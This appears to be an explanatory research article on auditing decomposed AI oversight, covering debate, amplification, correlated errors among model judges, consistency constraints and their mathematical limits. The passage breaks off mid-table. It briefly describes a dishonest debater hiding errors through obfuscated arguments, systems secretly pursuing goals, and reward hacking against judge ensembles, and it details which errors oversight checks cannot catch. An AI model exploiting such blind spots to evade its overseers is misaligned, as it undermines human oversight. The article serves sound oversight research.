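# Auditing decomposed AI oversight with global consistency constraints

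## Splitting a question into parts and checking them against the whole

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check directly. For example, a city might ask a model to compare two transit network designs, or a software company might ask one for a large code change, and no single reviewer would have time to grade the result properly. Researchers have tested methods for such cases in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using them in production.

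Most of these methods use decomposed oversight. A question may be too hard to judge as a whole even when its parts are not, so an overseer breaks it into subquestions, has models or people answer each one separately, and combines the answers. An auditor can then check whether the answers fit together, often without being able to check any single answer. For example, the items in a budget must add up to its total. If they don't, the auditor can tell that at least one figure is wrong without knowing any of the correct ones. It is less obvious what else the auditor can learn from the mismatch.

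### How overseers divide the work

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", where one person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge how well a model did. It proposes iterated amplification, in which a person poses subquestions one at a time, a copy of the model answers each, and the person combines the results into a final answer. For the transit network, copies of the model might estimate construction costs or likely ridership, and the person would decide how much each should count. The model is then trained to predict the answers that the person and the copies produce as a team. At first its replies are random and the person does all the work. It soon learns to answer easy questions, which improves the team's answers slightly and gives the model better examples to imitate.

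*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. The method relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In recursive debate, one debater backs a claim with subclaims, the opponent picks a subclaim to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can check. For example, a debater might state how many primes lie below a very large number and how many lie below half of it. If the total is false, the count for at least one half of the range must also be false, since two correct counts would add up to a correct total. The opponent picks a half with a false count, the debater splits that half again, and so on down to a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that one number is prime.

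Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a more everyday case. One model writes a large code change, and another disputes what a particular function returns, then what one library call does, and finally which version of the library runs in production. A person can look that up without understanding the rest. (The same paper deals with "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into pieces so hard that nobody can find the bad one.)

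In stepwise evaluation, no judge sees the whole argument. The research organisation Ought had experts build "claim trees", each with a main claim at the top, subclaims below it, and quotations from a text at the bottom. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely the claim was, given the material directly beneath it. The main claim was accepted only if every step passed. A debate judge, by contrast, usually reads the whole exchange before deciding.

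### Why the parts can all be wrong in the same direction

Splitting a question into parts doesn't guarantee that anyone can grade the parts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether a new AI system is safe to deploy. One subquestion might be how relevant an experiment on a different model is to that decision. This is narrower, but it is still a matter of judgement on which experts disagree, and there is no answer key.

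The pieces may also contain the same mistakes, because copies of one model have the same weights and training data, and human reviewers share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new system isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. If all ten assume the same theory of how such systems behave, an error in that theory undermines all of them.

Bias is error that persists in one direction over many answers, as when a labeller lets rule-breaking through whenever the user is polite. Noise is error that averages out, as when a labeller gives different verdicts on the same transcript on different days. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses the standard decomposition, in which error equals bias squared plus variance, where variance measures noise. On a multiple-choice test, a biased model keeps picking the same wrong option, while a noisy model's choice varies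 from one attempt to the next.

Asking more answerers cures noise and does much less for bias. If the errors of k answerers have an average correlation of ρ, they carry roughly the information of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, works through a panel of twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. They remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, while their averaged noise falls to 0.29 of one member's. The panel becomes steadier and hardly any less biased.

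Real model panels do better than that, but by less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The corresponding figures for human annotators on three datasets ranged from 4.0 to 5.8, so people also share errors, but to a lesser degree. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Using better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, and Hossain and colleagues found the same among the high-accuracy frontier judges they tested.

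### Constraints, and why agreement is not one

A global constraint is a condition that the correct answers to several subquestions must satisfy together, and that people know without knowing the answers. The residual is how far a set of answers is from satisfying the constraint. Probabilities or forecasts are coherent when they satisfy all the constraints that apply to them. For example, the chances of rain and no rain must add up to 100%, so 70% and 30% are coherent, but 70% and 40% are not and have a residual of 10 percentage points.

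Constraints come from several places. The breaches in this table are invented.

| Origin | What must hold | A breach |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic total | The parts add up to the whole | 40 primes in one half of a range, 35 in the other, 80 in the range |
| Law of probability | An event and its opposite have probabilities that sum to 1 | 70% for rain, 40% for no rain |
| Logical implication | Whoever accepts a claim must accept what follows from it | Accepting "the lease ended in March" and rejecting "it ended before June" of the same year |
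| Parent and parts | The answer to the whole question matches the answer composed from its parts | Calling a design cheaper overall after pricing every component higher |
| Base rate from a sample | The share of cases with a label matches the share in a careful random sample | Flagging 1.2% of cases where the sample has 3% |

These constraints are not equally reliable. The rules of arithmetic, logic and probability hold exactly and take no work to establish. Checking a parent answer against its parts is only as reliable as the rule for combining the parts. In one of the toy problems that Christiano and colleagues used, the question was the sum of a function over all inputs matching a pattern. The decomposition fixed one free position of the pattern at 0, then at 1, and added the two sums, so the combining rule is beyond dispute. For the transit network, someone has to decide how many minutes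 of delay a million dollars is worth, and a mismatch between the overall verdict and the parts may come from that weighing rather than from an error in any part. Base rates are estimates and have a margin of error.

Agreement among answerers is a weaker check than any of these constraints, which describe the true answers rather than the answerers. Disagreement on a question with one right answer proves that somebody is wrong, but answerers who all make the same mistake agree perfectly. In Kohli's panel, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them; nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point algebraically: an error common to all judges moves their scores together, so averaging doesn't remove it and their disagreement doesn't reveal it. The paper concludes that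 identifying such an error takes an external anchor or extra assumptions.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) show that logical constraints can expose some of the errors models share, but not all of them. They give models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and the claim that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, the auditor can tell that each has made an error without knowing which claim is true. But if both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are wrong even though they agree and satisfy the constraint. This is an undetectable error, meaning a pattern of errors that satisfies every constraint. On three of the datasets, after adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers found that 8% to 37% of the claims two models' text outputs jointly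 accepted were false in the typical pairing. Contradictions alone could certify only 2% to 11% as false.

### An invented example: the missing transcripts

Suppose models check 1,000 conversation transcripts for rule-breaking and flag 12. A careful random audit of the same traffic puts the rate near 3%, so the batch should contain about 30 cases. If all 12 flags are correct, the models missed about 18 cases, but we can't tell from these totals which transcripts they are.

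The base rate in this example is itself ground truth, though about the aggregate rather than any transcript in the batch, and someone had to estimate it by sampling. A more precise estimate requires a larger sample. If the auditors read 200 transcripts and find six violations, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.1% to 6.4%. The models' 1.2% falls inside it, so the audit hasn't shown that the models' rate is too low. With 60 violations in 2,000 transcripts, the interval narrows to about 2.3% to 3.8%. Reading 2,000 transcripts makes no sense for auditing 1,000, but the same sample would serve for a stream of millions, because precision depends on how many transcripts the auditors read and hardly at all on how many exist.

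*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Pinterest runs. Each day, the system draws a random sample of the content users saw. It samples risky and widely seen items more often, then reweights the results so that this doesn't distort the estimate of how common violations are. A language model labels the sample, and the team checks its labels against those of human experts. These checks matter a great deal when violations are rare. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it counts are false alarms.

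An audit's own errors therefore pass into the constraint. The usual correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to model judges:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the labeller catches, and specificity is the share of clean cases that it passes. If the auditors in the example catch every violation but wrongly flag 1% of clean transcripts, their 3% figure falls to (0.03 − 0.01) / 0.99, or about 2%. The batch would then hold about 20 violations, and the number missing would fall from 18 to about eight.

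Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report a similar real case in *Catching One in Five*, a study of an agent that takes food and drink orders, made by the company they work for. The agent's automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Part of the cause was that the gate did not use the findings of the model judge behind it. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted suspected bugs in 125, but the company had built the gate to fail only on crashes and a few fixed checks, so none of the notes reached it. The mismatch between zero flags and 23 defects could not identify this cause on its own, because it would have been the same if the judge had noticed nothing.

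### Detecting, locating and correcting

An auditor may want to use a constraint to detect bias (establish that the answers lean in one direction), locate it (find which answers contain the error), or correct it (replace the answers with ones closer to the truth). Evidence that a constraint can do one of these is not evidence that it can do the others.

For detection, one residual is weak evidence. A shortfall of 18 violations in a single batch may be partly due to chance, because 1,000 transcripts from traffic with a 3% violation rate usually won't contain exactly 30 violations. Chance is a much less likely explanation when ten consecutive batches come up short.

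Finding the 18 is harder. They are among 988 unflagged transcripts, so a reviewer who opens these at random finds one in about every 55. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a guide for researchers who use AI-made labels in statistical studies, explains that wrong flags are easy to find because the flagged pile is small enough for someone to read a good part of it, while missed cases make up a few percent of a pile that holds most of the data. The guide recommends sampling both piles and focusing on the unflagged items most likely to be missed cases. Choosing those items takes some knowledge of where to look, which the total doesn't provide.

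Correction needs a measure of accuracy. For probabilities, this is commonly the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Coherence alone does not ensure a low score. Someone who gives rain a 5% chance and no rain a 95% chance is coherent but scores 0.90 if it rains.

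In the transcript example, the total can be correct while the individual probabilities are far from correct. If we treat the models' labels as probabilities, 1 for the 12 flagged transcripts and 0 for the rest, the 18 misses give a Brier score of 0.0180. Spreading the missing 18 evenly gives every unflagged transcript a probability of 1.8%. This brings the total to exactly 30 and improves the Brier score to 0.0177, but the reviewer still has no reason to check any of the 988 unflagged transcripts before the others.

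## Proofs about which errors a constraint can reveal

Many constraints are linear equations, such as the requirement that items add up to their subtotals and totals, or that probabilities sum to 1. For these, linear algebra shows exactly which errors an auditor can detect and how many answers someone still has to check.

### The residual equation

Write the n correct answers as a list x and the constraints as m equations, Ax = b. Each row of the matrix A holds the weights of one equation, and b holds the known totals. The answerers don't supply x. They supply y = x + e, where e is the list of their errors. The auditor computes the residual:

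Ay − b = A(x + e) − b = Ae

The auditor can compute the residual Ae without knowing the correct answers, because they cancel. The residual is all that the auditor learns about the errors, so any error pattern e with Ae = 0 is undetectable, and adding such a pattern to other errors leaves the residual unchanged.

If none of the m constraint equations follows from the others, the undetectable errors in the n answers form a space of n − m dimensions, and ruling them all out takes at least n − m verified answers. This is because forcing all n errors to zero takes n independent equations. The constraints supply m of them, and each verified answer adds one by setting its own error to zero. Each independent constraint therefore reduces the minimum number of answers to verify by one.

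The auditor also has to choose carefully which answers to check. Suppose four answers form two pairs, each with a known total. Checking one answer in each pair is enough, because subtraction gives the other two. If the auditor instead checks both answers in one pair, the answers in the other pair could still be wrong by equal and opposite amounts.

When there are many answers and few constraints, the constraints remove few of the checks needed to guarantee that every answer is correct. For 1,000 transcripts and one exact total, that guarantee still takes 999 checks. Knowing the direction of the errors can help more than another equation. If the models sometimes miss violations but never flag a clean transcript, their errors can't cancel, so a correct total proves that every label is correct.

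In an invented example, four copies of a model each estimate the percentage of a city's trips that people make by a different means of transport, and the four figures must total 100.

| | Bus | Train | Car | On foot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Answer | 30 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 110 |
| Error | +10 | +10 | −5 | −5 | +10 |

The auditor sees only the answers and the residual of 10. The residual proves that the overestimates outweigh the underestimates by 10 points. The auditor can't tell which answers are wrong, because the residual would be the same if the bus figure alone were 10 too high or if every figure were 2.5 too high. The residual is also smaller than the total error, which is 30 points when we ignore signs.

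We can split these errors into +2.5 on every part, which produces the whole residual, and +7.5, +7.5, −7.5, −7.5, which sums to zero and so is undetectable. The squared errors sum to 250, and the undetectable component accounts for 225. A repair that brings the total to exactly 100 can therefore leave most of the error in place. The auditor would have to verify three of the four answers to rule out undetectable errors.

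### Separating bias from noise

A residual of 10 shows that this batch of answers contains an error, but not that the answerers are biased. Suppose each of the four answers has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 4. Their variances add, so the residual has a variance of 4 × 16 = 64 and a standard deviation of 8. If the noise is normally distributed, unbiased answerers would miss the total by 10 or more about 21% of the time.

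Averaging the residual over 25 independent batches reduces its standard error to 8/√25 = 1.6. A mean of 10 is then more than six standard errors from zero, so noise alone would almost never produce it.

Averaging removes only the noise, however. If the model always puts the bus share 10 points too high and the car share 10 points too low, the mean residual will be near zero whether auditors average 25 batches or 25,000. Conversely, if auditors use the same wrong total for every batch, unbiased answerers will produce a steady residual and look biased.

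### Locating errors with overlapping constraints

An auditor can't locate an error from one total, but can sometimes do so from several totals that overlap. For example, suppose the auditor knows the correct row and column totals for a table with three rows and three columns. If the cell in row 2, column 3 is 5 too high, the sums of row 2 and column 3 will each be 5 too high, and the other sums will be right. Assuming only one cell is wrong, the auditor can tell which one it is and how far off it is.

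That assumption matters, because other errors can add up to nothing:

| Errors | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −5 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column residual | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Statisticians call this rectangle a basic move. *Markov bases for two-way subtable sum problems* (2007) cites the well-known result that basic moves form a Markov basis for tables with fixed row and column totals. This means that a series of basic moves can turn any table of counts into any other with the same totals. Every undetectable error in such a table is therefore a combination of rectangles.

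The six row and column totals of a three-by-three table give only five independent equations, because the rows and the columns add up to the same grand total. A table with r rows and c columns has (r − 1)(c − 1) dimensions of undetectable error, which is 4 for this table and 81 for a ten-by-ten table. To rule out undetectable errors in the larger table, an auditor would need to verify 81 of its 100 cells, chosen so that the unverified cells contain no rectangle or longer closed loop.

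An auditor can locate a single error and can't detect a rectangle of errors at all. Other errors can be detected but not located. If the cells at row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 2 are both 5 too high, the totals are off by the same amounts as if the cells at row 1, column 2 and row 2, column 1 were both 5 too high, so the auditor can't tell which pair is wrong.

A general rule covers these cases. In *Decoding by Linear Programming*, Candes and Tao (2004) study a sender who encodes a message as a longer list of numbers, some of which arrive corrupted. The receiver multiplies the list by a matrix that turns every uncorrupted list into zero, which leaves only the effect of the errors, as in the residual equation. Applied to audits, one of their lemmas implies that S or fewer errors can be located uniquely if every undetectable pattern involves more than 2S answers. If two different sets of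 at most S errors explained the same residuals, the difference between them would be an undetectable pattern of at most 2S answers, which the condition rules out. The smallest undetectable pattern in the table has four cells, so the largest S that meets the condition is 1. With a single total, errors in two answers can cancel each other, so S is 0.

With many more constraints, the receiver can locate many more errors. Candes and Tao used linear programming to find the set of errors that fits the residual with the smallest total absolute size. In their simulations with random codes, this recovered the exact message when the list was twice as long as the message and fewer than about 17% of its numbers were corrupt. With a list four times as long, the figure was about 34%. Their proofs guarantee success only for much smaller fractions, below 0.04% in the cases they list. If half of the numbers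 in a list twice as long as the message may be corrupt, no method can correct every pattern of errors, because the list could take half its entries from the encoding of one message and half from the encoding of another.

Such methods assume that most answers are right, so they work poorly when the answers share a bias. Suppose all nine cells of the small table are 5 too high. Every row and column total is then 15 too high, and the explanation with the fewest errors is that three cells, one in each row and column, are 15 too high. An auditor who preferred that explanation would blame three answers for three times their actual error and clear the other six, which are also wrong.

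### Faulty meters in chemical plants

Process engineers have worked on the same problem for decades. A chemical plant has meters on its pipes, and in steady operation whatever flows into a unit must flow out. Engineers call a leak or a persistent meter bias a "gross error" to distinguish it from ordinary measurement noise. Bagajewicz's *Data Reconciliation and Instrumentation Upgrade. Overview and Challenges* reviews the tests they use for gross errors.

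The global test combines all the residuals into one number. If r is the list of residuals averaged over N measurements, and Q describes the variances and covariances of the noise, the test computes

N rᵀ(AQAᵀ)⁻¹r

Without gross errors, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of equations. A value above the critical level lets the engineer reject the assumption that all meters are sound. In the four-part example, AQAᵀ is 64, so a residual of 10 in one batch gives 100/64, or about 1.6, well below the 5% critical value of 3.84. A mean residual of 10 over 25 batches gives 39, well above the critical value.

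Bagajewicz points out that the global test shows neither where the gross errors are nor how many there are. The nodal test checks each balance separately, which narrows the search to the meters in that balance. The measurement test flags readings that would have to change a lot for all the balances to hold, but it may flag the wrong meter even when there is no noise. It would not help in the four-part example, because all four answers would get the same score.

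Better statistics can't remove this ambiguity. Bagajewicz calls two sets of gross errors equivalent when they have the same effect on the reconciled data, so that no test can tell them apart. In a numerical example, 12 units of fresh feed join a recycled flow. The mixed stream then splits into two outlets, carrying 10 and 2 units, and the recycled flow, which passes through another unit on its way back. The meter on the mixed stream reads 18. The meters on the recycled flow read 4 before the unit and 7 after it, although the two flows must be equal. Three pairs of faulty meters explain the readings equally well:

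| Faulty meters | True mixed stream | True recycled flow |
|---|---|---|
| Both recycle meters | 18 | 6 |
| Mixed stream and recycle before the unit | 19 | 7 |
| Mixed stream and recycle after the unit | 16 | 4 |

The mixed stream and the two stretches of recycle pipe form a loop. Extra flow around the loop enters and leaves each piece of equipment it passes, so every balance still holds, as the totals do with the rectangle in the table. Bagajewicz suggests that software report the whole set of suspects, in this case "any two of these three meters", rather than one pair.

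A leak creates a similar ambiguity. If the meter before a unit reads 100 and the meter after it reads 95, there may be a leak of 5, the first meter may read 5 too high, or the second may read 5 too low. In an audit of subquestions, a leak corresponds to a false constraint, such as a wrong rule for combining the parts.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

For tasks with no total, researchers have tried to estimate how often answerers are wrong by having several of them answer the same questions and comparing the answers. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) traces the idea to the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 studied how to grade doctors without knowing their patients' true conditions. Their method starts with a guess at each patient's condition, estimates each doctor's error rates from that guess, uses those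 rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle. In its basic form, the method assumes that doctors err independently of one another, given a patient's true condition.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, show what independence makes possible for yes-or-no questions. Two answerers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and both are wrong together at rate p₁₂, then

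agreement = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2p₁₂

With independent errors, p₁₂ equals p₁ × p₂, and the equation becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂)

Three answerers form three pairs, so there are three equations for three error rates. For example, suppose answerers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then (1 − 2p₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the first answerer's error rate, p₁, is 10% or 90%. The agreement rates are the same either way, because reversing everyone's answers doesn't change who agrees with whom. The method must therefore also assume that all three are better than chance. The error rates are then 10%, 20% and 30%, calculated without looking up any correct answers. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) handles larger groups using the related property that the covariance between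 two classifiers' answers is a product of one number for each classifier.

If the answerers' errors are not independent, there are too few equations to determine their error rates. N answerers have 2ᴺ − 1 unknown error rates, one for each answerer and one for each group that might err together. Platanios and colleagues count only 2ᴺ − N − 1 equations, one for the agreement rate of each group of two or more. The shortfall is N, so it grows with each added answerer. From the error rates that fit the observed agreement, they choose those that make the errors closest to independent.

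The method worked well on four classifiers that sorted noun phrases into 15 categories, such as rivers and vegetables. Each classifier used different evidence, such as the phrase's spelling or the verbs that appear with it. The estimated error rates differed from the true ones by 0.49 percentage points on average. Estimates that assumed strict independence and used three of the classifiers were off by 2.8 points on average, and some fell outside the possible range. The method was less accurate, off by 4.4 points, for eight classifiers that used brain scans to guess which of two passages a person had been reading.

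*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) added constraints between questions. If no phrase can name both a city and an animal, a set of answers that puts one phrase in both categories must contain an error. The method's estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies on four datasets. But it also treats agreement as a sign that an answer is correct, which is risky when the answerers share a bias.

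### How shared errors distort the estimates

The distortion can be large. Suppose three answerers face 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On 200 of them, all three share a misconception and answer wrongly. On the other 800, each errs independently 10% of the time, so each answerer's true error rate is 28%. Any two of them agree on all 200 misleading questions and on about 656 of the others, or about 85.6% of the total. From this agreement rate, the independence formula gives an estimated error rate of 7.8%, which is lower than the 10% it would give if the 200 misleading questions were left out.

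More data of the same kind can't correct this estimate. If the correct answers to the 200 questions were reversed, the recorded answers would be identical and the true error rate would be 8%. Gorbett and colleagues prove a version of this for their pairs of opposite claims. Swapping which claim is true turns an undetectable shared error into a shared success without changing any observation. They conclude that no further unlabelled statistics can raise the number of errors an auditor can certify unless the auditor assumes something about which claims are true. The check also becomes weaker as models become more consistent. A model trained to answer opposite claims consistently rarely contradicts itself, so almost all of its remaining errors are ones that contradictions can't expose.

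A solution that assumes independent errors can sometimes prove that assumption false. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) observes that an error rate on a finite test is a ratio of whole numbers, so a solution with an unresolved square root can't be right. In the example, the formula implies an irrational number of errors, about 78.1 in 1,000 questions. This proves that the errors in this sample weren't independent, but it doesn't show whether the true rate is 8% or 28%. Few real samples would satisfy independence exactly, so the check would also flag many harmless departures from it.

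Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a definitive test to compare them with. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* notes that ignoring dependence between tests can bias estimates of their accuracy and of how common the disease is. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, dependence is often likely, for example because two tests measure the same substance in the blood. An analyst can allow for dependence, but needs to know which tests are dependent. Agreement alone doesn't show this, and ideally the analyst would know it from how the tests work.

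Language-model judges are a hard case for these methods. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Dependence doesn't always ruin the estimates, since Platanios and colleagues got good ones despite strong dependence among their noun-phrase classifiers. But those classifiers were mostly right and were designed to use different evidence, and an auditor without correct answers can't confirm that a new panel is equally favourable.

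Shared errors can also reverse a ranking. Auditors sometimes treat the model that disagrees least with the consensus as the best. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) derives an exact formula for this when there are two possible answers:

disagreement = model's errors + consensus's errors − 2 × errors they share

Suppose the consensus is wrong on 10% of questions. A model that is wrong on 12%, none of them shared with the consensus, disagrees with it on 22%. A model that is wrong on 15%, including all the questions that the consensus gets wrong, disagrees on only 5%. The worse model looks much better because it shares the consensus's errors. The paper also shows that the difference between two models' disagreement rates can depart from the difference between their error rates by at most twice the consensus's error rate. Ranking models by disagreement is fairly safe if the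 consensus is nearly always right, but an auditor can't establish from disagreement that the consensus is that accurate.

### Alarms that don't assume independence

Corrada-Emmanuel's more cautious method makes no assumption about how the judges' errors are related. It goes through every possible answer key and finds which combinations of accuracies would fit the recorded answers, rather than estimating error rates. If no answer key allows all the judges to meet a required standard, at least one judge must fall short of it.

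The worked example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders decide whether model A or model B gave the better answer, or whether the two tied. One grader is GPT-4 and the other is the combined vote of the benchmark's authors. GPT-4 chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. The authors chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times.

Whatever the correct answers are, either GPT-4 or the authors must be right on two-thirds or less of the comparisons in some category (A, B or tie). If both graders were right on more than two-thirds of each category, the answer key could contain at most 5 As, because GPT-4 chose A only 4 times. It could contain at most 14 Bs, because the authors chose B 10 times, and at most 4 ties, because GPT-4 chose 3. Those limits add up to 23, but there are 25 comparisons.

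Corrada-Emmanuel reports that an alarm set at any standard above 46% would go off, but the published counts don't support that figure. An answer key with 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties allows both graders to get at least two-thirds right in every category, so only a standard above two-thirds is impossible to meet.

Actual performance was much worse than either limit. GPT-4 was right on only 14% of the ties, as judged by the majority view of human experts. The alarm can prove that some accuracy is at or below a given level, but not how far below.

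*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) explains two other limits. The alarm has no false positives if the test has a correct answer key, but it can't identify the judge at fault, because a different judge may fall short under each possible key. It also never goes off when judges give identical answers, since those answers might all be correct. The paper compares this to an error-correcting code that can detect only some errors.

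Such an alarm would miss errors that are common enough to matter. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two families of frontier models on four sets of financial questions and varied the questions in ten ways. Both families gave some wrong answers that were perfectly consistent.

### Adding information that agreement lacks

Bias in pairwise judgements can be undetectable for the same algebraic reason as errors in a total. Model judges often prefer longer and more elaborate answers, and a common remedy is to estimate this preference and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can't provide the estimate. In the usual statistical model, the judge's choice depends on the difference between two answers' scores, where

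score = quality + c × elaboration

and c is the strength of the bias. Adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting the same amount from c leaves all the scores unchanged. The comparisons therefore fit "elaborate answers are better" exactly as well as "the judge is biased towards elaborate answers". Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real judgements and found no difference in fit at all, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

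Standard corrections still produce a number because they assume that quality and elaboration are unrelated. This assumption helped in a controlled test of five inexpensive judges on 30 answers, of which five were fully correct. With the correction, the share of those five ranked at the top rose by 20 to 32 percentage points. The correction made results worse on two other benchmarks, SummEval and Nectar. In simulations, it stopped helping once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

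An auditor who controls the questions can avoid the assumption by showing the judge the same content in a plain version and an elaborate one. The two versions are equal in quality by design, so a preference for either must be bias. The auditor can similarly measure a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first by showing the same two answers in both orders.

The alternative is to verify some answers. Xu and colleagues used a small set of items of known quality to decide whether to apply the correction to a given judge and task. With ten or more items, they approved no harmful corrections in 6,000 decisions, although those decisions overlap so much that the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. Hossain and colleagues also recommend a small trusted set, which an auditor can use to estimate each judge's accuracy and find errors the judges share.

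## Repairing inconsistent probabilities and what is guaranteed

An auditor who finds a residual may still need a consistent set of answers, even when nobody can verify any of them. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, give the example of one author's estimates of how another would die: heart failure 33%, cancer 27%, any other disease 23%, and unnatural causes 12%. These cover every possibility but add up to only 95%. Lindley et al. compare reconciling such estimates to the work of a surveyor, whose measured angles and distances never quite fit the laws of geometry and who adjusts them until they do.

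Coherentization repairs an inconsistent set of probabilities by replacing it with the nearest coherent set. Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001) applied it to students' weather forecasts in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, and later researchers extended it to large panels. It has a mathematical guarantee of better accuracy, but that guarantee is easy to misread.

### Finding the nearest coherent answers

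Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that tomorrow will be warm, a 60% chance that it will rain, and a 10% chance that it will be both warm and rainy. None of these answers looks wrong on its own. The figures are invented, but *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) uses the same three events.

To repair inconsistent probabilities, we list the events and the elementary outcomes, which are all the ways the day could turn out. For each outcome, we write 1 for every event that happens and 0 for every event that doesn't.

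| Outcome | Warm | Rainy | Warm and rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm with rain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warm and dry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold with rain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cold and dry | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A set of probabilities is coherent exactly when it is a mixture of these rows, that is, a weighted average whose weights are at least zero and sum to 1. The weights are the probabilities of the four outcomes. If we plot each row as a point in space, the four points are the corners of a tetrahedron, and the coherent sets are the points on or inside it. Each face corresponds to a rule. Three of the rules are that "warm and rainy" can't have a negative probability, can't be likelier than "warm", and can't be likelier than "rainy". The fourth is

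P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) ≤ 1

The model's answers satisfy the first three rules and break this one, because 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.3.

The last step is to find the coherent point nearest to the stated probabilities. If q₁, …, qₙ are the stated probabilities, the least-squares repair is the coherent set p₁, …, pₙ that minimises

(p₁ − q₁)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²

In this example, the nearest consistent point is 70% for warm, 50% for rainy and 20% for both. It is the mixture that gives 20% to warm, rainy days, 50% to warm, dry days, 30% to cold, rainy days and 0% to cold, dry days. There is always exactly one nearest consistent point.

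The calculation is simpler when exactly one of the n events must happen. The repair then adds the same amount, (1 − the sum of the answers)/n, to each answer, as long as this leaves no answer below zero. The probabilities of the four causes of death would each rise by 1.25 percentage points.

The size of the breach can also be expressed in money. Suppose the model will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, priced at its stated probabilities. A bettor sells it a "warm" ticket and a "rainy" ticket for a total of $1.40 and buys a "warm and rainy" ticket for $0.10. The bettor is then $1.30 ahead and will owe at most $1 net, so the profit is at least $0.30 whatever the weather. This guaranteed gain is called an arbitrage profit, and the set of bets is called a Dutch book. A Dutch book is possible exactly when the prices are incoherent.

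### The guarantee and why it holds

We can compare the stated and repaired forecasts under each outcome by adding up the squared errors on the three questions. (The Brier score is this total divided by three.)

| Outcome | Stated (80%, 60%, 10%) | Repaired (70%, 50%, 20%) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm with rain | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Warm and dry | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Cold with rain | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
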